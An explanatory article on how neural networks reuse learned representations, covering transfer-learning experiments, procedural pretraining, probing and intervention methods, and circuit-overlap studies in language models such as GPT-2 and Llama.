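# Reuse of learned internal representations across tasks, and whether an AI system trained for one purpose stays limited to it

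## What does it mean for a network to reuse what it has learned?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts step by step using examples of a task. What the network learns this way is often useful for other tasks. Engineers have long relied on this, for example by taking a network that sorts everyday photographs and training it further to sort medical scans. The large language models behind today's chatbots go further, since one broadly trained model can translate, write programs and draft contracts. This may be a problem for anyone who wants a system that is very good at one job and incapable of others. How serious the problem is depends on what "reuse" means, and the word covers several claims that need different evidence.

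### How training works

A network for images receives the brightness values of the pixels. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum (one common rule turns negative sums into zero) and passes on the result, called its *activation*. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training. The last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each dog breed.

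Before training, a network's weights are random, and so are its answers. Training requires examples, usually with known right answers, and a formula called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more examples. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that controls the size of the step. Boston University's course notes *NN I* compare this method, called gradient descent, to a walker lost in foggy mountains who looks for the steepest way down, takes a few steps and looks again. Gradient descent may not reach the lowest possible loss, and no step of it assigns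 a meaning to any unit.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied instead on chess knowledge built mainly by hand. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chip that recognised about 8,000 patterns on the chessboard, each with its own value, and combined the values into a score for the position. People made or tuned the large majority of these patterns and values. One table scored rooks according to whether an enemy pawn stood on the rook's file, what blocked the way, how many rooks stood clear of their own pawns, and how close the file lay to the centre. A special rule gave a rook about half the usual credit when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, and the designers call that rule critical to the second game of the 1997 match. The team added several patterns that year to fix particular weaknesses they had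 found by studying their 1996 defeat. They also used two automated tools. One found patterns whose exact weights made little difference, and the other showed that the team had set the values for pawn shelter too low.

The people who wrote the rook table can say what it is for, but nobody wrote the individual weights in a trained network, which is what researchers mean when they call modern systems "grown". Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, takes the phrase from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic. He explains that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the mechanisms inside the network emerge from these. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the readable code that AI engineers write from the numbers that code adjusts,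 which are the AI itself. Developers can still shape the result by choosing the data, so the contrast with Deep Blue does not by itself establish, as some writers conclude, that nobody can hold a grown system to its intended use.

Most current systems go through more than one round of training. *Pretraining* is the first, broad stage, which for a language model means predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, often example answers for the model to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, and a reward determines how its weights change.

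### Representations, features and circuits

A *representation* is the pattern of activity inside a network that encodes something about its input or task. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activity is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A *feature* is one property that the network encodes, usually as a direction in that space. The further the activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. Researchers first looked for features in single units and found some in image networks, such as wheel detectors. In language models, most units respond to many unrelated words and concepts, so Anthropic's researchers searched for combinations of units. Amodei reports that they found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model.

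In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for calling a direction in a network's activity a feature. Activity along the direction must predict that a concept is present, and it must also causally affect behaviour connected with that concept. They caution that the direction researchers find may be only one of several ways the network encodes the concept.

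A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei gives the example of a language model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas triggers a feature for Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The model could in principle reuse a circuit for "located within" to answer thousands of other questions.

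### Three claims about one dog classifier

Suppose a network has learned to identify a dog's breed from a photograph. Its early layers respond to edges, and its deeper layers respond to textures such as fur and to more complex shapes. The last layer converts these features into a score for each breed.

A hospital now wants to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It replaces the network's last layer with one that has the outputs it needs, trains that layer on labelled X-rays, and leaves the other layers unchanged. If detectors for the outline of an ear also help find the outline of a heart, the new system benefits from the old training. The claim about *transfer* is that a representation could serve another task after some retraining.

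Suppose next that the hospital keeps both last layers, so that a single network scores breeds and hearts. Both scores may depend on the same edge detectors. Or the heart score may depend on a part of the network that hardly affects the breed score, even though the two share all their early layers. *Reuse* in the strict sense means that one trained model uses the same internal structure for several tasks, and we can't tell whether it does from a diagram of the layers.

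*General problem-solving* is the even stronger claim that a model trained for one purpose can solve other kinds of problems without retraining. The original classifier cannot. Given an X-ray, it returns the name of a dog breed, because it has no other outputs. Its edge detectors may be very useful for building a radiology model, but the classifier itself is of no use to a radiologist. Evidence of transfer is therefore weak evidence about what a finished system can do, although it may show a good deal about how easily someone could adapt that system to another purpose.

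### Testing for transfer and for general ability

In a real counterpart to the dog example, Bar, Diamant and colleagues (2015), in *Chest pathology detection using deep learning with non-medical training*, used the internal activity of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to detect diseases on 433 chest X-rays. Combining this activity with GIST, an older kind of image description, they reached an AUC between 0.87 and 0.94, depending on the disease. The AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. The result shows that the representation carries medically useful information, but not how much the everyday photographs contributed, since a network that was never trained on them might do as well.

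The proper test of reuse is a comparison with training from scratch. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained the same architectures twice, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. On photographs of the retina, a standard large network scored 0.964 from random weights and 0.967 from ImageNet weights. With only 5,000 training images, the gap widened to 0.922 against 0.946, but two smaller networks still gained almost nothing. Training was also considerably faster when they kept only the overall scale of the ImageNet weights and none of the learned patterns, so a benefit from pretraining does not prove that any features carried over.

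One comparison can't show whether pretraining helps all networks. *CheXtransfer* (2021) tested a broader set of newer models on chest X-rays and found that ImageNet pretraining does give a statistically significant gain. "Some retraining" can also mean anything from training a new last layer to retraining every weight. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) took a network of seven billion weights that had learned from natural images and trained only a new last layer, leaving the rest unchanged. It did worse than networks about eighty times smaller that they had retrained throughout.

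To test a model for general problem-solving, researchers give the finished model kinds of problems that were not in its training, allow no further training, and count the successes. These problems are called held-out tasks. They are hard to choose for a language model, because its training text is so vast that its developers may not know which kinds of problems it contained. Barez and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, since posing the problem differently might have brought it out.

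### Why reading a network is not enough

Reuse is a claim about a model's internals, so testing it requires examining them. The most common tool is the *probe*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, and trains a separate small classifier to predict some property from them. A *linear* probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so it has little capacity to work out the answer by itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and then decoded the state of the board from its activations.

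A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because the probe is added from outside and its result doesn't depend on the network's own later layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later layers can use. For example, the breed classifier's activity might reveal whether a photograph was taken outdoors, because grass leaves traces in the texture detectors, even if the breed scores don't depend on that information.

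Experiments on language show that probes can decode information that a network does not need for its task. Belinkov reviews work in which probes extracted a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that more complex probes could memorise them. Ravichander and colleagues built training data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the resulting model. Finding the same property at the same layer during two tasks therefore does not show that both tasks rely on it.

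An *intervention* can show that a network reuses what it has learned. Researchers delete, replace or add internal activity while the network runs and observe what happens to its output.

- To delete a property, they take the direction *w* that a probe has found and subtract from the activity *h* whatever lies along it: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*. The rest of the network then runs on *h*′. If performance drops substantially, the deleted information contributed to it. The name for this is amnesic probing.
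- To replace activity, they run the network on one input, copy part of its activity, and insert it at the same place while the network processes another input. If the answer shifts towards that for the first input, the copied part carried information that the network uses. This is activation patching.
- To add activity, they strengthen a feature directly. Anthropic did so with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model, Amodei recalls, brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

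To establish reuse, one must also show that intervening on the same structure changes performance on both tasks. In the hospital's two-headed network, one would delete an edge feature and check whether the breed scores and the heart scores both get worse, and whether deleting an arbitrary direction does less harm.

Interventions also have weaknesses, and Barez and colleagues list several. Unchanged performance after a deletion does not prove that the network ignored the deleted information, because it may have used a redundant copy elsewhere. Deletion may also be incomplete or damage neighbouring concepts. The results of patching depend on which layer, component and position in the text the researcher chooses. Adding activity can affect several features at once. A successful intervention is good evidence that some activity influences some behaviour, but much weaker evidence for any complete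 account of how it does so.

### Degrees of generality, and two kinds of narrowness

General problem-solving ability means success on many kinds of problem, including kinds that the system was not trained to solve. It comes in degrees. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Deep Blue, which could not play even checkers, with the algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo, which also mastered chess and Atari video games. In this example, it is the training method that is general. The developers trained a separate network for each board game, and a network that has learned only Go cannot play chess. The same page acknowledges that no mature formal theory of generality exists, and instead compares two newcomers to a town: one memorises the routes she needs, while the other studies the map and can drive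 anywhere. Researchers try to distinguish these two kinds of learning in a machine by testing it on tasks held out of its training. Without a formal theory, a claim that a model is "general" is only as informative as the list of problems used to support it.

"Narrow" is also ambiguous. A system can have *narrow data*, meaning that it was trained on only one domain, as the dog classifier was trained only on dogs. Or it can have a *narrow purpose*, as when a company takes a language model with broad pretraining and offers it only as an assistant for tax returns. Both may be described as specialised AI. It is an open question whether the classifier could ever develop wider abilities from its data. The tax assistant had wider abilities before the company chose its purpose, so the question is whether later training removes them or restrictions on its use prevent people from accessing them.

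## How much does learning one task help with another?

The standard test of transfer compares a pretrained network with one trained from scratch. Researchers train a network on task A, copy some of its layers into a new network, give the remaining layers random weights, and train the result on task B. They then compare it with a network of the same architecture trained only on task B. If the pretrained network ends up more accurate, learning task A has improved the final result. If both end up equally accurate but the pretrained network needs fewer examples, learning task A has saved data or computing time. Pretraining often provides one of these benefits without the other, so a claim that it "helps" means little unless readers know which one the researchers measured.

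During the new training, researchers can either *freeze* the copied layers, which keeps their weights fixed, or retrain them along with the rest of the network. Freezing is the stricter test, because the copied layers then contribute only what they learned from task A.

### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured transfer one layer at a time. Networks trained on natural photographs almost always learn first-layer detectors for edges at particular angles (Gabor filters) and for blobs of colour. The last layer is specific to its task because it has one output per class. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between, and the experiment was designed to find out where.

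The researchers divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. The network trained only on B classified 62.5% of test images correctly, which served as the baseline. For every number *n* from one to seven, they then built further networks and trained them on B:

- The *transfer* network took its first *n* layers from the network trained on A. The layers above them started from random weights.
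- The *self-transfer* network took its first *n* layers from the network already trained on B, and again the layers above them started from random weights.

They trained each of these once with the copied layers frozen and once with all layers learning.

The self-transfer network may look pointless, since it relearns a task that its own lower layers already come from. It is needed because copying can do harm even when the task stays the same. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and if one cuts the network between them, new upper layers may not find the same combination again. With frozen layers, the loss of accuracy can be split up as follows:

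baseline − transfer = (baseline − self-transfer) + (self-transfer − transfer)

Cutting the network accounts for any loss in performance from the baseline to the self-transfer network, and using features learned for another task accounts for any further loss in the transfer network.

One or two frozen layers transferred almost perfectly. With three to five, accuracy fell, mainly because the cut separated layers that had been trained together, since the self-transfer network lost accuracy too. With six or seven, the self-transfer network nearly returned to the baseline because gradient descent had only one or two layers left to relearn. The transfer network still lost accuracy, by 8 percentage points with seven layers copied, so this loss came mostly from features specialised for A. Without the self-transfer control, the losses in the middle of the network would also have been attributed to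 specialised features.

Two random halves of ImageNet are very similar; each contains, for example, about half of the 13 kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ImageNet split into 551 classes of man-made objects and 449 natural classes, and the loss in accuracy at the seventh layer grew from 8 points to 25. Features transferred between these dissimilar groups still worked better than random, untrained weights. When the researchers froze layers of random weights, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third onwards, although they allow that other settings might have made random weights work better.

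When all layers could learn, the transfer networks beat the baseline by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when they started with at least five transferred layers. This gain was unexpected because B was already a large dataset. Longer training does not explain it, since the self-transfer networks trained just as long and still scored 1.4% below the transfer networks. A plausible explanation is that the transfer networks had trained on twice as many different photographs, and some benefit remained after 450,000 further training steps. The averages come from few runs because each network took nine and a half days to train.

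### When pretraining only saves time

A network that starts from random weights may only need more training to match a pretrained one. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested this on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 training photographs in which a network has to draw a box around each object and name it. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. After 180,000 training steps, the usual stopping point, a standard network with ImageNet pretraining scored 40.3 and the same network from random weights scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3, so pretraining had saved training time but had not improved the final accuracy.

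Even with the longer schedule, the network trained from scratch saw fewer images in total, because pretraining had already gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million images about a hundred times. The researchers then reduced the number of COCO images, each time choosing the training settings that worked best for the pretrained network.

| COCO images used for training | AP from random weights | AP with ImageNet pretraining |
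|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining improved the final score only when training data was limited, either in the number of images or in the objects and categories they contained. With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch fitted those images as well as the pretrained one but did much worse on new ones, and better settings raised its score only to 5.4. PASCAL VOC has about 15,000 training images but fewer objects per image and fewer categories than COCO. Training from scratch never caught up there, reaching 77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining.

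The kind of task also mattered. When a box had to match the object's outline closely to count as correct, the networks trained from scratch scored about one point higher. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that learning to classify ImageNet photographs teaches a network little about exact positions.

### Learned features or a better starting point?

Raghu and colleagues, who found that ImageNet weights added little to the diagnosis of retinal photographs, also found that few of the copied features were useful. They compared each layer's activity before and after training on the retinal images. Pretrained networks changed clearly less than randomly initialised ones only in the lowest two layers or blocks of layers. When the researchers copied only some of the lowest layers and randomised the rest, the first layer gave the largest gain in training speed. Edge filters computed from a formula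 worked equally well in that layer, so its benefit did not depend on training on ImageNet.

Keeping only the scale of the pretrained weights sped up training and also improved accuracy when images were scarce. With 10,000 retinal images, a standard large network reached an AUC of 0.933 starting from ordinary random weights, 0.944 from random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones, and 0.948 from the pretrained weights themselves. In this case, about three quarters of the benefit of pretraining came from scale.

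*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) separates the effect of feature reuse from that of low-level statistics by cutting the new task's images into blocks and shuffling them. Shuffling breaks up larger shapes but preserves the pixel values and the low-level statistics that depend on them. If pretraining helps by supplying detectors for larger shapes, its advantage should shrink on the shuffled images, and any advantage that remains must have another cause. The researchers concluded that feature reuse matters a great deal, especially when the new images share visual features with the old ones. However, the gain in training speed did not depend on feature reuse, and low-level statistics contributed much of it.

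The results on medical images and on ordinary photographs are therefore compatible. Retinal images contain no ears or wheels, so most of what a network has learned about everyday objects doesn't help with them, but its well-scaled weights and edge detectors still do.

### From text to images and proteins

All these experiments tested transfer from one picture task to another. A more ambitious test used the *transformer*, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words when the input is text but can also represent other kinds of data. Its *attention* layers move information between tokens, and its *MLP* layers process each token separately.

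*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) reports an experiment with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers froze its attention and MLP layers and adapted it to numerical computation, image classification and protein fold prediction. For each task, they trained only the input and output layers, the numbers that mark each token's position, and the parameters that rescale activity between layers. The model performed about as well as networks fully trained from scratch, and the researchers suggested that attention layers trained on language may be suited to computation in general.

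A later critique, *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), traced part of this result to how learning rates were tuned. The best learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) differs between a network with mostly frozen weights and one trained from scratch. If researchers use a poor rate for the network trained from scratch, it performs worse than it could, which makes the frozen model look better by comparison.

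Even with better tuning, performance equal to training from scratch would show that GPT-2's frozen layers are sufficient for these tasks, but not that learning language made them better at the tasks. The new input layer can also translate pixels or amino acids into a form that suits the frozen layers, so some of the adaptation happens outside them.

### Training on rules without meaning

Researchers have recently studied transfer in the opposite direction, asking whether a model learns language faster if it first trains on meaningless symbols. Simple programs can generate unlimited amounts of such *procedural data*. One source is a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all sequences of correctly nested brackets. Another is a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Because this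 data contains no facts or vocabulary, any benefit for language must come from its structure or from some side effect of having trained at all.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) used formal languages in this way, and Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), credit it with showing that such data can be more useful per token than ordinary text. Their own study begins by testing simple skills in very small transformers. In one test, the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and then has to give the partner of one symbol. Accuracy rose from about 10% to 98% when the model was trained on nested brackets beforehand.

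Other combinations lowered performance. A model that had first learned to delete duplicates from a list scored 44.6% on adding numbers written in reverse, compared with 76.4% for a model with no earlier training and 91.0% for one first trained on a cellular automaton. Copying fewer weights could also help. On the paired symbols, the model that had learned to delete duplicates scored 18.9% with all its weights carried over and 88.9% with only its attention layers carried over, so what its MLP layers had learned evidently interfered with the new task.

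Jiang and colleagues also tested the explanations that had weakened earlier claims about transfer. When they shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, which keeps the symbols' frequencies but destroys the rules, the benefit disappeared. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' scale, accuracy dropped sharply. Unlike the gains on retinal images, these gains cannot be explained by scale alone.

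The researchers then gave larger models a short course of procedural data before ordinary training. About two million tokens, equal to 0.3% of the web text in the comparison, let a model reach the same loss as one trained without it, using only 55% of that text. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematical text, with somewhat more procedural data. Adding more procedural data did not always help further. Some of the benefit carried over to later tasks. A model with 124 million weights solved a few short programming exercises, while its counterpart without the procedural stage solved none in up to 80 attempts.

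Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used larger models, with 400 million to 3 billion weights. Their automaton is a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small network with random weights determines how the cells change. Every training sequence comes from a different random network, so the model cannot memorise the rule. To predict the next grid, it has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers argue that a reader does something similar with a text whose topic and conventions emerge as it goes along.

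After 164 million tokens of this, they replaced the layers that handle the vocabulary and trained the models on text. The largest model ended with 6% lower *perplexity* (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better) than one trained on text alone. It reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster, counting the tokens of both stages. The advantage was larger at 3 billion weights than at 1.6 billion, and larger than the advantage from a first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which guards against the objection raised to the GPT-2 experiment.

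Gains in reasoning from the automaton stage were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, the share solved within four attempts was 36.5% with the automaton stage and 25.9% without it. On the programming test HumanEval, the difference was not statistically significant.

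Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found more limited transfer in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained small models first on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on a limited amount of English, Dutch and Chinese. Every kind of initial training matched or lowered the loss on language, and even random numbers helped slightly. With the best kinds, models needed only about 60% as many tokens to reach the baseline's loss. But on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, the average effect of the non-language data was close to zero. Even on tests of syntax, where the researchers had expected artificial grammars to help most, no kind of data added more than two percentage points.

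Training first on English Wikipedia worked far better than on any of the symbolic data, and it did raise test scores by a little over one point. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that automata worked better than ordinary text as a first stage. The results may differ because of how much language the models were trained on afterwards. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on billions of tokens, so a little more text at the start probably added little that was new, whereas Veitsman and colleagues deliberately kept language scarce.

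The findings also differ on which part of the model provides the benefit. Jiang and colleagues got their best results on ordinary text when they kept only the MLP layers. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers were most important and that keeping the MLP layers made results worse. The two groups used different automata, programs and model sizes, so either finding may be specific to its setting. Nobody has yet shown that the effect persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. There is good evidence that structure without meaning can speed up language learning, at least in models of up to 3 billion weights, but much weaker evidence that it produces any lasting improvement in reasoning.

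### What a transfer gain establishes

The best of these experiments directly support the claim that a representation could serve another task after some retraining. Frozen layers trained on one half of ImageNet work for the other half, and the controls with shuffled data and shuffled weights rule out the simplest explanations for the procedural results. How much a representation helps depends on the similarity of the tasks, the layers copied and the amount of new data, and it can also make performance worse.

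Transfer experiments do not show that one network uses the same structure for several tasks. A transfer network in the ImageNet experiment has no outputs for the original classes, so it performs only the new task. If its copied layers continue training, they may also lose features learned on the original task. Raghu and colleagues found that one of their small networks lost some of its inherited edge filters while training on retinal images. Frozen layers keep their weights, but the new layers above them may rely on different features than the original network did. Only interventions during both tasks could show whether a network uses the same structure for each.

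Transfer gains also don't show that a model trained for one purpose can solve other kinds of problem. Lee and colleagues' models could not have completed a sentence after the automaton stage, because their training data had contained no words. They still needed training on billions of tokens of text before anyone tested their English or arithmetic. Learning 1.6 times faster shortens that training but does not replace it. Testing a model on tasks it wasn't trained on gives better evidence. For example, researchers train a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then measure whether its scores in other subjects have changed.

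## Do language models use the same internal structure for different tasks?

To test for reuse in the strict sense, researchers intervene on one trained model while it performs each task. Some compare *components*, the parts of the architecture that carry out a computation. Others compare content, for example by checking whether the same activity encodes "multiply the digits" when the model writes Java and when it writes Rust.

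### Naming a person and naming a colour

An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far and collects information mainly from those with the highest weights. GPT-2 Medium, one of the four sizes of GPT-2, has 384 heads in total.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in this model. In the first, the text describes Matthew and Robert having fun at school and breaks off after "Robert gave a ring to". The right next word is "Matthew", the indirect object, and the model always ranked it above "Robert". In the second task, the text lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first so that the model replies with a colour.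 The model always gave one of the three listed colours, but the right one only 49.6% of the time.

To find the circuit for each task, the researchers used *path patching*, a stricter form of activation patching. They patched one head at a time and made later components keep their old activity, apart from the ones under study, so any change in the result must have come through the chosen path. The researchers first looked for the heads that affect the answer directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards. They found three steps in each task:

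| Step | Naming the person | Naming the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs in the list and in the question |
| Direct attention | *Inhibition heads* steer later heads away from "Robert" | *Content gatherer heads* steer later heads towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | *Mover heads* copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, which left 32 heads that belonged to at least one of the two circuits. Of these, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Of the other seven, the first task relied on the three inhibition heads and one *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of the repeated name, and the second relied on the three content gatherer heads.

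The inhibition heads were active during the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. The researchers therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

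The higher score shows that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours as well as for names. It does not mean that the model could solve the task unaided, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could intervene.

Merullo and colleagues had chosen the colour task because its strategy looked similar, and they found less overlap in other tasks. In one, the model has to complete a year so that a war ends after it begins. Of the 18 components in that circuit, four also belonged to the colour circuit and three to the circuit for names. Of the 16 components in the circuit for naming a country's capital, four were shared with both the colour and name circuits, and all four were mover heads.

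The overlap between the two main tasks also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks, and in GPT-2 XL none were. Several heads in GPT-2 XL still played the same role in both tasks, but they were not among the most important in both. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths for doing the same work. If so, a large model may follow the same steps for two tasks but use different heads to carry them out, which would not be reuse in the strict sense.

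Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out how it did so. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The finished model used the inserted addition circuits for both kinds of question. Gradient descent can evidently adapt an existing circuit to a related operation, though this experiment does not show how often that happens when the circuit has not been inserted beforehand.

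### Shared parts without a shared algorithm

Two tasks can have overlapping circuits without sharing an algorithm. For example, an MLP layer near the bottom of a model might convert every token into a form that the later layers need. That layer would appear in the circuit for every task, and deleting it would lower every score. An experimenter who tested only two tasks might mistake this overlap for a shared algorithm, so the comparison also needs unrelated tasks.

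In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its example circuits.

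They did all this at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, a part was a whole attention head or MLP layer, and each model had between 234 and 1,188 parts. At the fine level, a part was a single *neuron*, which is one unit inside an MLP layer, and each model had between about 229,000 and 350,000 parts.

The first measurement was *consistency*, meaning how much of an example's circuit belongs to the circuit for the task as a whole:

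consistency = average over examples of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

Here *S* is the task's circuit, *C*ᵢ is the circuit for example *i*, and the bars count the parts in each set. The second measurement was *specificity*. The researchers set the activity of a task's own circuit to zero and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that task. They then subtracted the average loss on the same task when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. A result near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on it no more than removing another task's circuit does on average.

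Li and Subramani used two automated scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate the effect of patching a part without patching it. They multiply the difference in that part's activity between two inputs by a slope, which indicates how strongly the activity affects the score of the right answer. The two methods calculate the slope differently.

| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of heads and MLP layers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% |
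| Consistency of neurons (median) | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity of heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity of neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Across addition problems, a model used largely the same attention heads and MLP layers but hardly any of the same neurons. Deleting another task's circuit did almost as much harm as deleting the task's own, so those heads and layers were not specific to addition or to any other task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but so few neurons recurred from one example to the next that we can learn little from a neuron circuit about how the model performs the task in general.

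In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP layers and 3 attention heads. One of the heads directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the text itself, so it probably does not implement a method of adding or reasoning. Addition was a partial exception to the general pattern. When Li and Subramani deleted only the components that addition did not share with the comparison task, accuracy on addition fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

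The two scoring methods produced the same broad contrast but different circuits. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts in both by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

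This makes any single overlap figure hard to interpret, including the 78% from GPT-2 Medium. That figure is also not comparable with the EAP-IG figures, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, while MLP layers made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in two of the newer models.

Two tasks may also use the same component but depend on different features in it. Networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so a single MLP layer handles many at once. Li and Subramani tested this in one model, Gemma 2 2B, by building circuits from features instead of neurons. They got the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity down into a small number of active features. The feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so using features did not yield a stable circuit for each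 task either.

Li and Subramani object that earlier studies of circuit overlap do not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This objection is fair when the evidence is a percentage of overlap. The case for a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium is stronger, because the year task overlapped little with the other two and changing four attention heads had the predicted effect on other heads. Li and Subramani accept that the common components may be reusable building blocks that help a model generalise. They did not test models with more than 4 billion weights, or tasks that require long answers or several steps.

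If many tasks depend on the same component, altering it to change one behaviour may affect all of them. Methods that alter a direction in the model's internal activity, rather than a whole component, are less prone to this problem.

### The same content in different forms

Components may be too coarse a unit for studying reuse. Another approach is to test whether a model encodes the same content in the same way when it appears in different forms. The simplest case is the same question asked in two human languages. A model could learn separate representations for each language, or one representation of the meaning and separate machinery for reading and writing each language.

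In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to the programmer Willison's summary in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they found that the same prompt in three languages passes through similar circuits.

English makes up most of the training text of many models, so a circuit shared across languages might simply be an English one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a test of this possibility, in which researchers retrained models with different proportions of English. Shared representations emerged even when no language dominated the training text. The researchers could also change the output language by intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers, as one would expect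 if the model determines much of the content first and puts it into a particular language near the end.

Models may represent tasks in a similarly general way. Given pairs such as "hot, cold" and "up, down", a language model can infer that it should answer "left" with "right". *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on how models encode such a task. Hendel and colleagues (2023) found *task vectors*, single lists of numbers that can summarise the examples. Todd and colleagues (2024) traced similar *function vectors* to the activity of attention heads. Inserting a function vector made the model apply the corresponding rule, and combining vectors worked to a limited extent.

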